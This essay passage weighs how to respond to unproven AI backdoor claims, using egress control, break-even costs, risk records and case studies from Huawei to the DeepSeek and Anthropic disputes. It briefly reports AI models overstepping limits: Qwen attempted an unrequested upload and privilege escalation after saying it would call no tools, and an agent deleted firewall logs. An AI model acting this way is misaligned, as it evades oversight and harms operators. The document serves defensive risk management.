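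NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) applies these ideas to the design of a whole network. NIST compares the traditional design to an airport, where passengers clear security once and can then move freely around the boarding area. A zero trust network puts the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protection. Each time a user or program requests access to something, one component decides whether to allow it and another enforces the decision. Connections from inside the company's own building are treated the same as any other.

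For the coding agent, this means permission to read one folder doesn't cover other folders, and permission to download a software package doesn't cover uploading a file. A checkpoint can still do little about an agent that misuses access it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs, which record the network's traffic. Because its permissions allow it, the agent deletes the logs.

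Egress control applies least privilege to outgoing connections. The company blocks all of these connections by default, then approves the few addresses that the task needs, such as the site that supplies software packages. Cornelißen also recommends blocking the internal address where cloud servers fetch their access keys, and switching off the Linux feature that Qwen used to try to gain administrator rights in another of Cohere's tests. The company should log blocked attempts, since that is how Cohere noticed the upload.

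The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that a person approve outgoing connections when a mistake would have serious consequences. But a coding agent can make hundreds of connections a day, and people asked to approve each one would soon approve everything without looking. It is more realistic to ask for approval only the first time the agent connects to a destination.

The filter also has to cover requests to look up internet addresses, because an agent can hide data in such a request even if it never connects to the address. If the agent needs a code-hosting site, the company should approve only its own account there.

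Wes suggests starting with one workflow. The company checks what the agent can actually reach, removes any upload permission the task doesn't need, and confirms that the task still works. This tests the company's own access controls, which it can inspect and repair without reaching any conclusion about the model.

### The break-even probability

"Assume breach" sets no stopping point, because there is always another control to add. NIST wants the checks to balance security against availability, usability and cost, but doesn't specify what the balance should be. A short calculation can help decide whether to add a particular control.

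Suppose that without the control there is a probability *p* of losing an amount *L* during the coming year. The expected loss is *pL*. If the control removes a fraction *r* of the loss, it saves *prL* on average. It is worth its cost *C* when

*prL > C, or p > C / (rL)*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If it is 0.3%, a team can decide to use the control without knowing whether the chance of a loss is 1% or 10%, because the control is worth its cost in both cases.

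Suppose the electricity company would lose $2 million if somebody stole its source code through the coding agent. Egress control costs $5,000 for the year and removes 95% of the loss. The control is worth buying if the chance of theft that year is above 5,000 / (0.95 × 2,000,000), or about 0.26%.

Replacing the model would cost $400,000, mostly for retesting and for rewriting the software around it. If the replacement were certain to be safe, it would remove the whole $2,000,000 loss, so without other controls it would be worth the cost if the probability of a backdoor were above 20% (400,000 / 2,000,000). But once egress control is in place, only $100,000 of the loss is left, so replacing the model would cost more than it saves even if the company were certain that the model has a backdoor.

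Judging each precaution on its own can lead to the wrong choice. At a 30% chance of theft, egress control saves $570,000 on average and costs $5,000. Replacement looks worthwhile on its own because it saves $600,000 and costs $400,000, but it saves only $30,000 more than egress control.

Suppose the agent can also read the passwords to the control systems, and a thief could use them to cause a blackout costing $500 million. The table shows the break-even probabilities for both losses.

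| Precaution | $2 million loss | $500 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Egress control | 0.26% | 0.001% |
| Replacement, without egress control | 20% | 0.08% |
| Replacement, after egress control | Never pays | 1.6% |

With $500 million at stake, egress control leaves $25 million exposed, so replacement is worth its $400,000 cost if the chance is above 400,000 / 25,000,000, or 1.6%. A company could easily think the chance is higher than that. Before spending the $400,000, though, it should ask why a coding agent can read those passwords at all. Moving them elsewhere might take a day, and it brings the possible loss back down to $2 million.

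### What the figures leave out

In the formula, *p* is the chance of a loss within the year, which is lower than the chance that the model has a backdoor. If there is a 2% chance of a backdoor and a 10% chance that somebody would use it against this company this year, *p* is 0.2%. That is slightly too low to justify egress control against the $2 million loss.

But egress control also stops accidental uploads and agents that follow instructions from hostile web pages. If those add another 1%, the total is 1.2% and the filter is clearly worth having. Replacing the model helps much less with these risks, because the same web page can trick a different model. The calculation should include every cause that a control would stop, which usually favours restrictions over replacement.

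The replacement might have a backdoor too, so the company should compare the break-even figure for replacement with the difference between the two models' risks. With the earlier figures of 2% and 1.5%, the difference is half a percentage point, well below the break-even figure of 1.6%.

The 95% is the least certain number in the example. It hardly matters for egress control, since a filter that removed only 80% of the $500 million loss would still pay for itself if the probability were about one in 80,000. It matters a lot for the decision about replacement, which pays only above a probability of 8% if the filter removes 99% of the loss, but above 0.4% if the filter removes 80%.

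To measure how well its filter works, the company can tell a harmless test agent to get a dummy file out by any means it can find, and count how often the agent succeeds. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing whether agents can get past their safeguards. The company can run such a test without knowing the backdoor's trigger, and the findings about the filter also apply to whichever model it uses next.

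The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 million as no worse than a certain loss of $5 million. A company that would go bankrupt in a blackout may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

### Offline chat

The model in the office has no tools and no network access, so it can't upload anything. Cornelißen sees no acute problem with using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next this way.

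The team should check that the chat is offline. Some chat programs automatically load pictures from web addresses in the model's answer, and a model could put a customer's details into such an address. The request fails on a computer with no connection, but it might succeed on an ordinary office laptop.

The remaining risk is bad answers. If the company thinks these could cost it $20,000 a year, a $400,000 replacement isn't justified, however likely they are. A rule that staff check anything important before relying on it costs little, and the company needs that rule for any language model.

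The threat model has to change if people start using the chat for something else. For example, someone who copies a script from the chat window and runs it on a networked computer has made an offline model part of a coding system without approval.

### The coding agent

Egress control protects the source code from theft but doesn't stop flawed code, because the company itself moves that code past the filter and deploys it.

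Code review deals with this more directly. In CrowdStrike's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned Tibet. If reviewers caught four-fifths of the vulnerable programs, those shares would fall to 3.8% and 5.4%. Reviewed code from prompts that mention Tibet would then be much safer than unreviewed code from ordinary prompts, so a company worried about the trigger would reduce its risk more by reviewing code than by avoiding the trigger.

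This assumes that reviewers catch the same share of both. They might do worse against a saboteur, who would try to make flaws look like honest mistakes. Automated scanners have the same weakness, because they look mainly for known patterns. A company with few reviewers could reserve its most careful reviews for code that handles logins, payments and control systems, where a subtle flaw would be worth planting.

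The agent shouldn't be able to approve its own changes or alter the record of what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and logs that agents can't write to. It also recommends monitoring for mismatches between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does. Such monitoring would have flagged Qwen's upload attempt, which followed a decision to call no tools.

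### Advice in the control room

Bad advice could do the most damage in the control room, and egress control would prevent practically none of that damage, because the model doesn't have to contact anyone to cause it. If the model recommends switching off a line on a cold evening when the neighbouring lines are almost at capacity, an engineer who follows the advice could cause a blackout.

The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out running a power grid. A model that only advises is not quite an agent in their sense. But an engineer who has followed 500 good recommendations may not check the next one carefully, and there is then little difference between advising and acting.

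One remedy is to compare the model's advice with other models' answers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends this because a compromised model may give noticeably different answers. It acknowledges that comparing models may take too much effort when little is at stake.

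Comparing two models' answers works only if the models are independent. Two rival companies may have trained their models on the same poisoned web page, or one may have trained its model on the other model's answers. Models without backdoors also disagree. If two models differ on 10% of 200 questions a day, engineers have 20 disagreements to settle each day, most of them not caused by a backdoor.

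For this job, the company has a better check than a second language model. Conventional software can calculate the load on every line if one is switched off, and it follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. Suppose that the model saves the control room $300,000 a year, that a blackout would cost $500 million, and that running the calculation on every recommendation costs $200,000 a year and prevents 90% of blackouts caused by bad advice. The best choice depends on the chance that the model's advice would otherwise cause a blackout this year:

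| Chance of a blackout from unchecked advice | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.044% | Use the model without the check |
| 0.044% to 0.2% | Use the model with the check |
| Above 0.2% | Stop asking the model |

The check pays above 200,000 / (0.9 × 500,000,000), or about 0.044%. With the check in place, the model is worth only $100,000 a year and leaves $50 million exposed, so above 0.2% the company does better without it. (Replacing the model for $400,000 never makes sense here, because it costs more than the model saves in a year.)

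A 0.2% chance is one in 500, and it has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage. It would be hard to show that a language model is safer than that, which is a good reason to keep it out of the control room even if no one has claimed it has a backdoor. The company can keep using the same model in the office, where it can do little harm.

### When a threat should leave the model

The team should remove a threat from the threat model when the path to harm no longer exists. If the coding agent no longer has network access, the team can remove the threat of uploads. It can also remove threats to data the company no longer holds and threats from a model the company no longer runs.

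A threat can also become too unlikely to affect any decision. This happens when the highest probability anyone on the team can defend is below the break-even probability of every available control. The team should then stop debating the threat and list it as an accepted risk, so that they can revisit it if a control gets cheaper or the possible loss grows.

A year without incidents justifies lowering the estimated likelihood of a backdoor slightly, but not removing it from the threat model, since the event that triggers it may not have happened yet. An accusation should not be listed as a separate threat if the accuser can't say what the hidden behaviour would do or what it would damage. In that case, the company has no specific attack path to block and can only rely on its general limits on access.

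When the team removes a threat from its threat model, it should also reconsider the controls it added for that threat. Otherwise the list of controls only grows, as Herley warns. Reconsidering them is much easier if someone wrote down which threat each control was for.

### What should reopen it

*Threat modelling*, the UK Health Security Agency's rules for its own teams, requires a new threat model for every system at least once a year, and also after a significant change, a security incident or a connection to a new outside service. For an AI model, a new version of the weights should count as a significant change even if the model's name stays the same. So should a new tool, data source or job.

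NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. A checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, shows whether the company is still running the version it approved. It doesn't show that the version is clean, because somebody may have tampered with the model before the developer published it.

A company should reopen the question if news about the model could change a decision. Suppose that replacing the model is worth the cost only if the chance of a loss is above 1.6%, and that the team puts that chance at 0.5%. New evidence would have to more than triple the estimate to change the decision. A rival's accusation with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the estimate to about 1%, so the company can keep using the model. A finding with a ratio of 12, from a laboratory with no stake in the matter, would raise it to almost 6%, and the company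 should then reconsider replacing the model.

By this standard, a working trigger, a leaked document or a prosecution would justify a meeting. The team should also test again when a better scanner becomes available, since the old weights can still be scanned. It learns almost nothing when ten more websites repeat the same accusation, or when another company bans the model without giving evidence. The team should write these conditions down before the next headline appears, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose conditions that suit the conclusion it already prefers.

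### Recording a risk that nobody has tested

Under the UK government's code, organisations using a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and have controls to reduce it. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so these requirements presumably cover many of them. The European standards body ETSI (2026) has since published a standard with baseline security requirements for AI.

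Government Security Group's *Performing a security risk assessment* provides a template for such records. Each risk has a description, a named owner and a score, which is likelihood multiplied by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The description names a threat actor, what they might do, the weakness they would exploit and the consequences.

This format needs some changes for a possible backdoor. There may be no threat actor, so the description should cover accidents too. The scores are also too coarse. Unless the team adds finer steps, a 2% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "Unlikely", the lowest likelihood, and get a 1. With $2 million at stake, egress control is well worth buying at 2% but a waste of money at one in a million. A range of probabilities next to the break-even figure is more useful than a score.

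The electricity company's record for its coding agent might read:

- **Risk:** The agent sends source code outside the company because of a backdoor, an accident of training or hostile instructions on a web page. The loss could reach $2 million.
- **Tested:** 3,000 ordinary tasks produced no unrequested uploads, so on similar tasks the rate is probably below 0.1%. The filter stopped 95 of 100 attempts to get a dummy file out.
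- **Not tested:** Triggers that nobody on the team thought of. No available test can rule them out.
- **Estimate:** A chance of 0.3% to 3% a year without controls.
- **Decision:** Keep the model, with egress control. Accept the remaining expected loss of $300 to $3,000 a year.
- **Depends on:** The filter stays on, and the control-system passwords stay out of the agent's reach.
- **Owner:** The head of software engineering.
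- **Review:** 1 December 2027, or sooner if the weights, tools or data change, or if someone publishes a working trigger.

People are most likely to leave out the line about what nobody has tested. Without it, a new manager reading the file tends to take "we found no backdoor" to mean "there is no backdoor". The UK government's *Principles of effective cyber security risk management* treats accepting uncertainty as a separate principle, partly so that people know they can ask for help. A head of engineering who has signed a record that includes what was not tested can reopen the question later without admitting a mistake.

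## How governments have acted on unproven claims

Governments face the same uncertainty as the electricity company, but their decisions bind thousands of other organisations, and a ban hurts a supplier even if it has done nothing wrong. When governments restrict a product without proof of a backdoor, they usually rely on one or more of three grounds. They may allege a fact, such as that a chip contains a remote off switch. They may point to leverage, meaning that the supplier could misuse its product, either by choice or because a foreign state forces it to. Or they may cite a lack of assurance, meaning that nobody has shown them that the product is safe enough. Officials often mix these grounds in one announcement, though each needs different evidence.

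### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has let a foreign government look more closely at its products than almost any other supplier has. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearance and searched the source code of equipment used in British networks. From 2014 an oversight board led by British officials checked the centre's work and reported every year.

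The worry was that the Chinese state might use Huawei's equipment to spy on British networks or shut them down. In its first three annual reports, the board concluded that the centre had dealt with the risks well enough. In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", and in 2019 it was more critical.

One reason was that the inspectors couldn't confirm that the networks were running the code they had read. Engineers convert source code into the file that the equipment runs. If repeating the conversion gives a different file, nobody can confirm that the equipment's file came from that source code, and Huawei's process was too untidy for the inspectors to do this reliably. Outsiders who tried to repeat the training of a language model would face much the same problem.

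The inspectors also found that the code was bad. The software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe memory-copying command the name of the safe one. Chinese intelligence, or anyone else, could exploit flaws like these without having to get them planted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

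After more than eight years, the inspectors had reported hundreds of flaws but no deliberate backdoor, and the board had less confidence than when it started. Messy code makes a search more likely to miss something, so finding no backdoor in it is weaker evidence that there isn't one. A large language model would be even harder to inspect because it has no source code to read.

In January 2020 the British government called Huawei a high-risk vendor, excluded it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. In July British ministers told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. They expected the January and July decisions together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.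 They explained that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and that the National Cyber Security Centre could no longer be confident of vouching for the redesigned products.

Huawei complained that the decision was about American trade policy, not security. The complaint had some merit, because the trigger was a sanction and nobody had announced a new discovery in the equipment. But the stated reason was also real, since the centre had barely coped with products it had studied for years. The seven-year deadline fits a lack of assurance much better than a belief in a working backdoor, because a government that believed Beijing could switch off its phone network would be unlikely to leave the equipment in place that long.

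### Chinese claims about Nvidia's chips and Claude Code

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that the American company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. It publicly offered two pieces of evidence: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

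The lawmakers' proposal was real. A bill called the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. But if the H20 already had one, its sponsors would have had less need to require it, so the bill is if anything slight evidence against the claim. The experts' remark, if accurate, was about what Nvidia could build, which is different from what it had built. (In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location-checking software, which customers could choose to install.)

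Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, in which he argued that hackers could exploit a secret off switch. His argument is stronger than a bare denial because Nvidia would risk its business everywhere if somebody found such a switch, and its customers have physical access to the chips. But the post didn't provide what the regulator had asked for. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had demanded convincing proof of security, and no company can prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function.

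The regulator published no technical finding to support the claim. Within two weeks, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. China was trying to build up its own chipmakers, so it had a reason to discourage purchases whether or not the chip had a backdoor.

A year later, another Chinese claim was much easier to test. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry accused Claude Code of having a "security back-door vulnerability" through which it could send a user's data to a remote server without consent. The ministry named the affected releases, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and told users to uninstall the program or upgrade it. Anyone with one of those versions can watch what it sends. The advice to upgrade also implies that later versions were acceptable, so the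 ministry had at least some idea of what a clean version would look like, whereas the regulator never gave Nvidia a comparable indication of what would be acceptable.

### How American exclusion orders work

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's help. Kaspersky offered its source code for inspection, but this couldn't answer the objection, because a later update could still add malicious code. Congress then passed its own ban, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld it. The judges considered how likely the software was to compromise federal systems and how much harm that would do, and didn't require proof that Kaspersky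 had misused its access.

Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to the Kaspersky affair. The act created a council that investigates suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council accepts referrals from inside and outside the government, reviews public and non-public information, and recommends whether to exclude a supplier. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The supplier can reply and go to court, but it may never see all the evidence.

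The first order under the act, in 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies' systems. The law firm Wiley notes in *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* that the order gave no justification. The government had sent its reasons to Acronis separately, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned the software itself or the company.

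### The order to remove DeepSeek

American officials first restricted DeepSeek because of the data its app collects, and none of the concerns they cited depends on a backdoor. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes how Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek on state devices within weeks of the app becoming well known. New York's governor cited surveillance and censorship by a foreign government, and the governor of Texas cited "data-harvesting AI". Later in 2025, CyberScoop reported that a House committee had called DeepSeek's website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering.

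*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a federal order that the government made public in a notice on 20 October 2026. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. The order doesn't apply to national security systems. It carries a release date of 24 July, but *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

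Mullin's main ground is the Chinese government's leverage over DeepSeek. The company's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the government wide powers over private companies' systems, so anything an official types into DeepSeek might reach Chinese intelligence. Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. Mullin also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Of the reported grounds, only this one clearly applies to a downloaded copy of the weights, and the word "may" makes it almost impossible to refute.

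The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. These sources are decent evidence about the app and the hosted service, but practically no evidence about a weights file running on an agency's own computers. The order also bans products that never contact DeepSeek, so it covers more than its reasons support.

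A better argument for the wide version was available. If an agency can switch to an equally good model at almost no cost, even a tiny probability of harm justifies switching, and a simple rule saves officials from working out which copies are safe. But that argument is about convenience, and it would apply equally to any other supplier that agencies could easily do without.

An agency that wants to keep DeepSeek has to ask within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as a mission it couldn't otherwise perform. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Mullin encourages agencies to monitor their traffic, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity until the removal is complete. The same precautions would be useful with whatever replaces DeepSeek. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning,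 accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

### Proposals for wider restrictions

The DeepSeek order leaves private companies free to use Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government was relying on procurement limits and support for American competitors, with no blanket ban. The government had not put the developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models. In July, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* relayed an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had tried to introduce de facto bans and were trying again after the release of Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The article quotes Chinese experts who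 attribute the push to fear of losing a monopoly.

The arguments for restricting Chinese models mix security concerns with allegations of theft and commercial interests. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly questioned whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials". Theft might justify sanctions, but it has no bearing on whether a bank can safely run the resulting model. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which serves both industrial policy and security. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, *Global Times*, 2026) dismisses the warnings as an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. *Global Times*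 is a state newspaper and would publish this whether or not the models were safe, but the commercial motive it complains about is real.

The most detailed proposals came on 20 November, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on US-based infrastructure, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, from contractors' work for the government (with a narrow waiver) and from high-risk functions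 in critical infrastructure.

On security, the committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, their evidence includes the research on insecure code after politically sensitive prompts, and tests showing that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks. The second finding is alarming, but banning American companies from using the model would do little to prevent such attacks, because an attacker can download such a model whatever rules the target follows. The committees themselves cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

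Rest of World found that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, and nothing made public since August seems to contradict that. Cohere's October report described an attempted upload whose cause is unknown, and Mullin wrote only of what models "may" contain. The House report has a classified annex, and officials may know more than they have published.

### Whether models are like Huawei's equipment

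The committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, base much of their case on an analogy with Huawei and its rival ZTE. Congress heard warnings about both companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think a model will be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people can download, alter and rename it, and build it into other products.

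This argument is good for tracing models but weaker for replacing them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model also doesn't require workers to climb cell towers, as replacing Huawei's equipment can. Huawei's equipment needs software updates throughout its life, so the company keeps some access to it, whereas a downloaded weights file stays the same unless the customer replaces it.

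The analogy does show why a company might avoid a model it believes is clean. Suppose that avoiding a Chinese model today costs $1 million and replacing it in three years would cost $5 million. If the company is neutral about risk, avoiding the model is cheaper when the chance of a forced replacement is above 20%. That chance depends mostly on what the US government decides, so officials can make the model a bad investment just by talking about a ban. The company's decision would then reflect what it expects the government to do, and would be very weak evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

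### Labelling, retraining and standards

The House committees also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. With such a label, Cursor's customers would have known that they were using a model derived from Moonshot's, and a bank could have used that fact in its threat model. Labelling does not require anyone to establish whether a model has a backdoor. However, buyers may treat the label as a judgment of whether the model is safe, and a "Chinese" label does not show which copy of the weights someone used, who retrained it or what the agent can reach.

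Retraining a Chinese model in the United States, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, would reduce censorship and some unwanted behavior, but it wouldn't show that a hidden trigger had been removed. A government that accepted any retrained model as safe would mostly be relying on where it was retrained.

Security standards look more promising to me than either, though they take work to write. A standard could apply the same tests to every model, whatever its origin, and limit what an agent may do until its operator has restricted its access. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This weakness can be measured and can arise without anyone planting it, so a standard could set a maximum rate for following such instructions and let a corrected model pass. In *Red Lines*, CNAS recommends that the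 Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and establish best practices for testing models from untrusted developers on cloud services.

Three days is enough for a large laboratory to look for accidental flaws in a model, but it could not rule out planted triggers however long it tested. If officials published such assessments without saying this, readers would take a quick pass to mean that the model was safe.

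### The case for bans

People who favour a ban usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 first. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A promise from even an honest Chinese developer is therefore less reliable than it would be elsewhere, because the state could order the developer to break it and lie about doing so.

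How far the law reaches is disputed. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the law and people's rights, and lawyers hired by Huawei argued that the state had no legal power to make the company plant backdoors. Critics replied that a Chinese company couldn't realistically go to court to refuse a secret request. The critics' argument seems stronger, but the state's ability to make such demands isn't evidence that it has made any.

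The law should still affect the probability of a backdoor. If legal pressure doubled the chance of an attempt, the hypothetical 2% prior used earlier would become 4%. The same adjustment applies to every Chinese developer, so it can't explain why an order names DeepSeek and leaves out Alibaba.

When a state can act matters more than the law's exact wording. It can demand customer data from a hosted service, or a malicious update from a network supplier, at any time. To tamper with a weights file that somebody has already downloaded, it would have had to give the order before the file was published. A state's leverage over the developer is therefore a strong reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's website, a moderate reason to be careful about new versions, and a weak reason to delete an old file from an isolated computer.

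Another Chinese rule, which gets less attention, has required companies since 2021 to report security flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. If this rule covers AI models, the government could learn of an accidental weakness before most customers do and exploit it without asking anyone to plant a backdoor.

A ban is also more practical for small agencies, which don't have the staff to restrict an agent properly and can follow "don't use it" more easily than a rule about folders and outgoing connections. But a ban can give them a false sense of safety if they then connect an American agent to all their systems. A rule that kept all language models away from a power grid's controls would protect the grid better than one that kept away only Chinese models.

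### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the U.S. government treated an American developer's control over its own models as the danger. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

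According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, whether or not they contained a backdoor. Anthropic clearly had this ability, since every developer can train its next version differently. The dispute was over whether the ability, combined with Anthropic's objections to certain uses, is the kind of danger the law covers.

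On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2-1 to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

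A federal court in California had ruled the other way in August, finding that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Both rulings can stand because the department had used two different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the Washington court, which is part of the same 2018 act as the DeepSeek order, refers to "any person". That wording may help explain how a domestic company with no alleged ties to an enemy could qualify.

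On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The trade association CCIA shares some of these concerns and argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

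As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case, and the September ruling still stood. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

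The government is right that an army has a problem if it relies on software whose maker might withdraw or change it, however good the maker's reasons. But every closed model that a company hosts or updates has this problem, and a contract, a second supplier or a fixed copy of the weights would solve much of it. A downloaded copy of Qwen is in one respect safer than Claude, because Alibaba can no longer change it. The Pentagon presumably doesn't believe that Qwen is safer overall, which suggests that a maker's ability to influence a model can't be the whole test of whether the model is safe.

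### Who has to prove what

The table gives the main ground for each decision and shows who had to persuade whom.

| Decision | Main ground | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Britain limits and then removes Huawei | Lack of assurance | Huawei had to satisfy the inspectors |
| China summons Nvidia | Claim of fact | Nvidia had to show that there was no backdoor |
| China warns about Claude Code | Claim of fact | The ministry named versions that others could check |
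| US agencies remove Kaspersky | The Russian state's leverage | Kaspersky had to answer a fear about future misuse |
| US agencies remove DeepSeek | The Chinese state's leverage, plus possible malware | Agencies have to justify keeping it |
| The Pentagon designates Anthropic | The developer's own influence over its models | Anthropic had to persuade a court that the department was wrong |

In most of these cases, the supplier or its customers carried the burden of the unproven claim. That is reasonable for ordinary purchasing, because a government is a customer, and customers can refuse a product without proving that anything is wrong with it. It is less reasonable when the decision binds private companies or publicly labels the supplier a danger, because the refusal then works like an accusation.

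It also matters whether the supplier could meet the burden of proof. Huawei could have tidied up its code and made its build process repeatable, as the oversight board told it in detail. Nvidia was given no such list of fixes, so it could only deny the charge. DeepSeek could perhaps answer the malware claim by opening its training records, but agencies would still have a good reason to avoid its servers, because the company would remain subject to Chinese law whatever an inspection of its models showed.

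Secrecy makes a claim harder for a supplier to rebut. Acronis received reasons that the public didn't, but a supplier that sees only part of the evidence has to guess what to rebut. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing how an agency caught a spy may help the next one. A judge or an independent inspector with clearance can examine the evidence instead, though judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

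The 2018 act requires officials to review exclusion orders at least once a year. When they review the DeepSeek order, they can ask whether it should still cover weights that an agency runs on its own isolated machines. That question would be easier to answer if Mullin had written down what evidence would change his mind.
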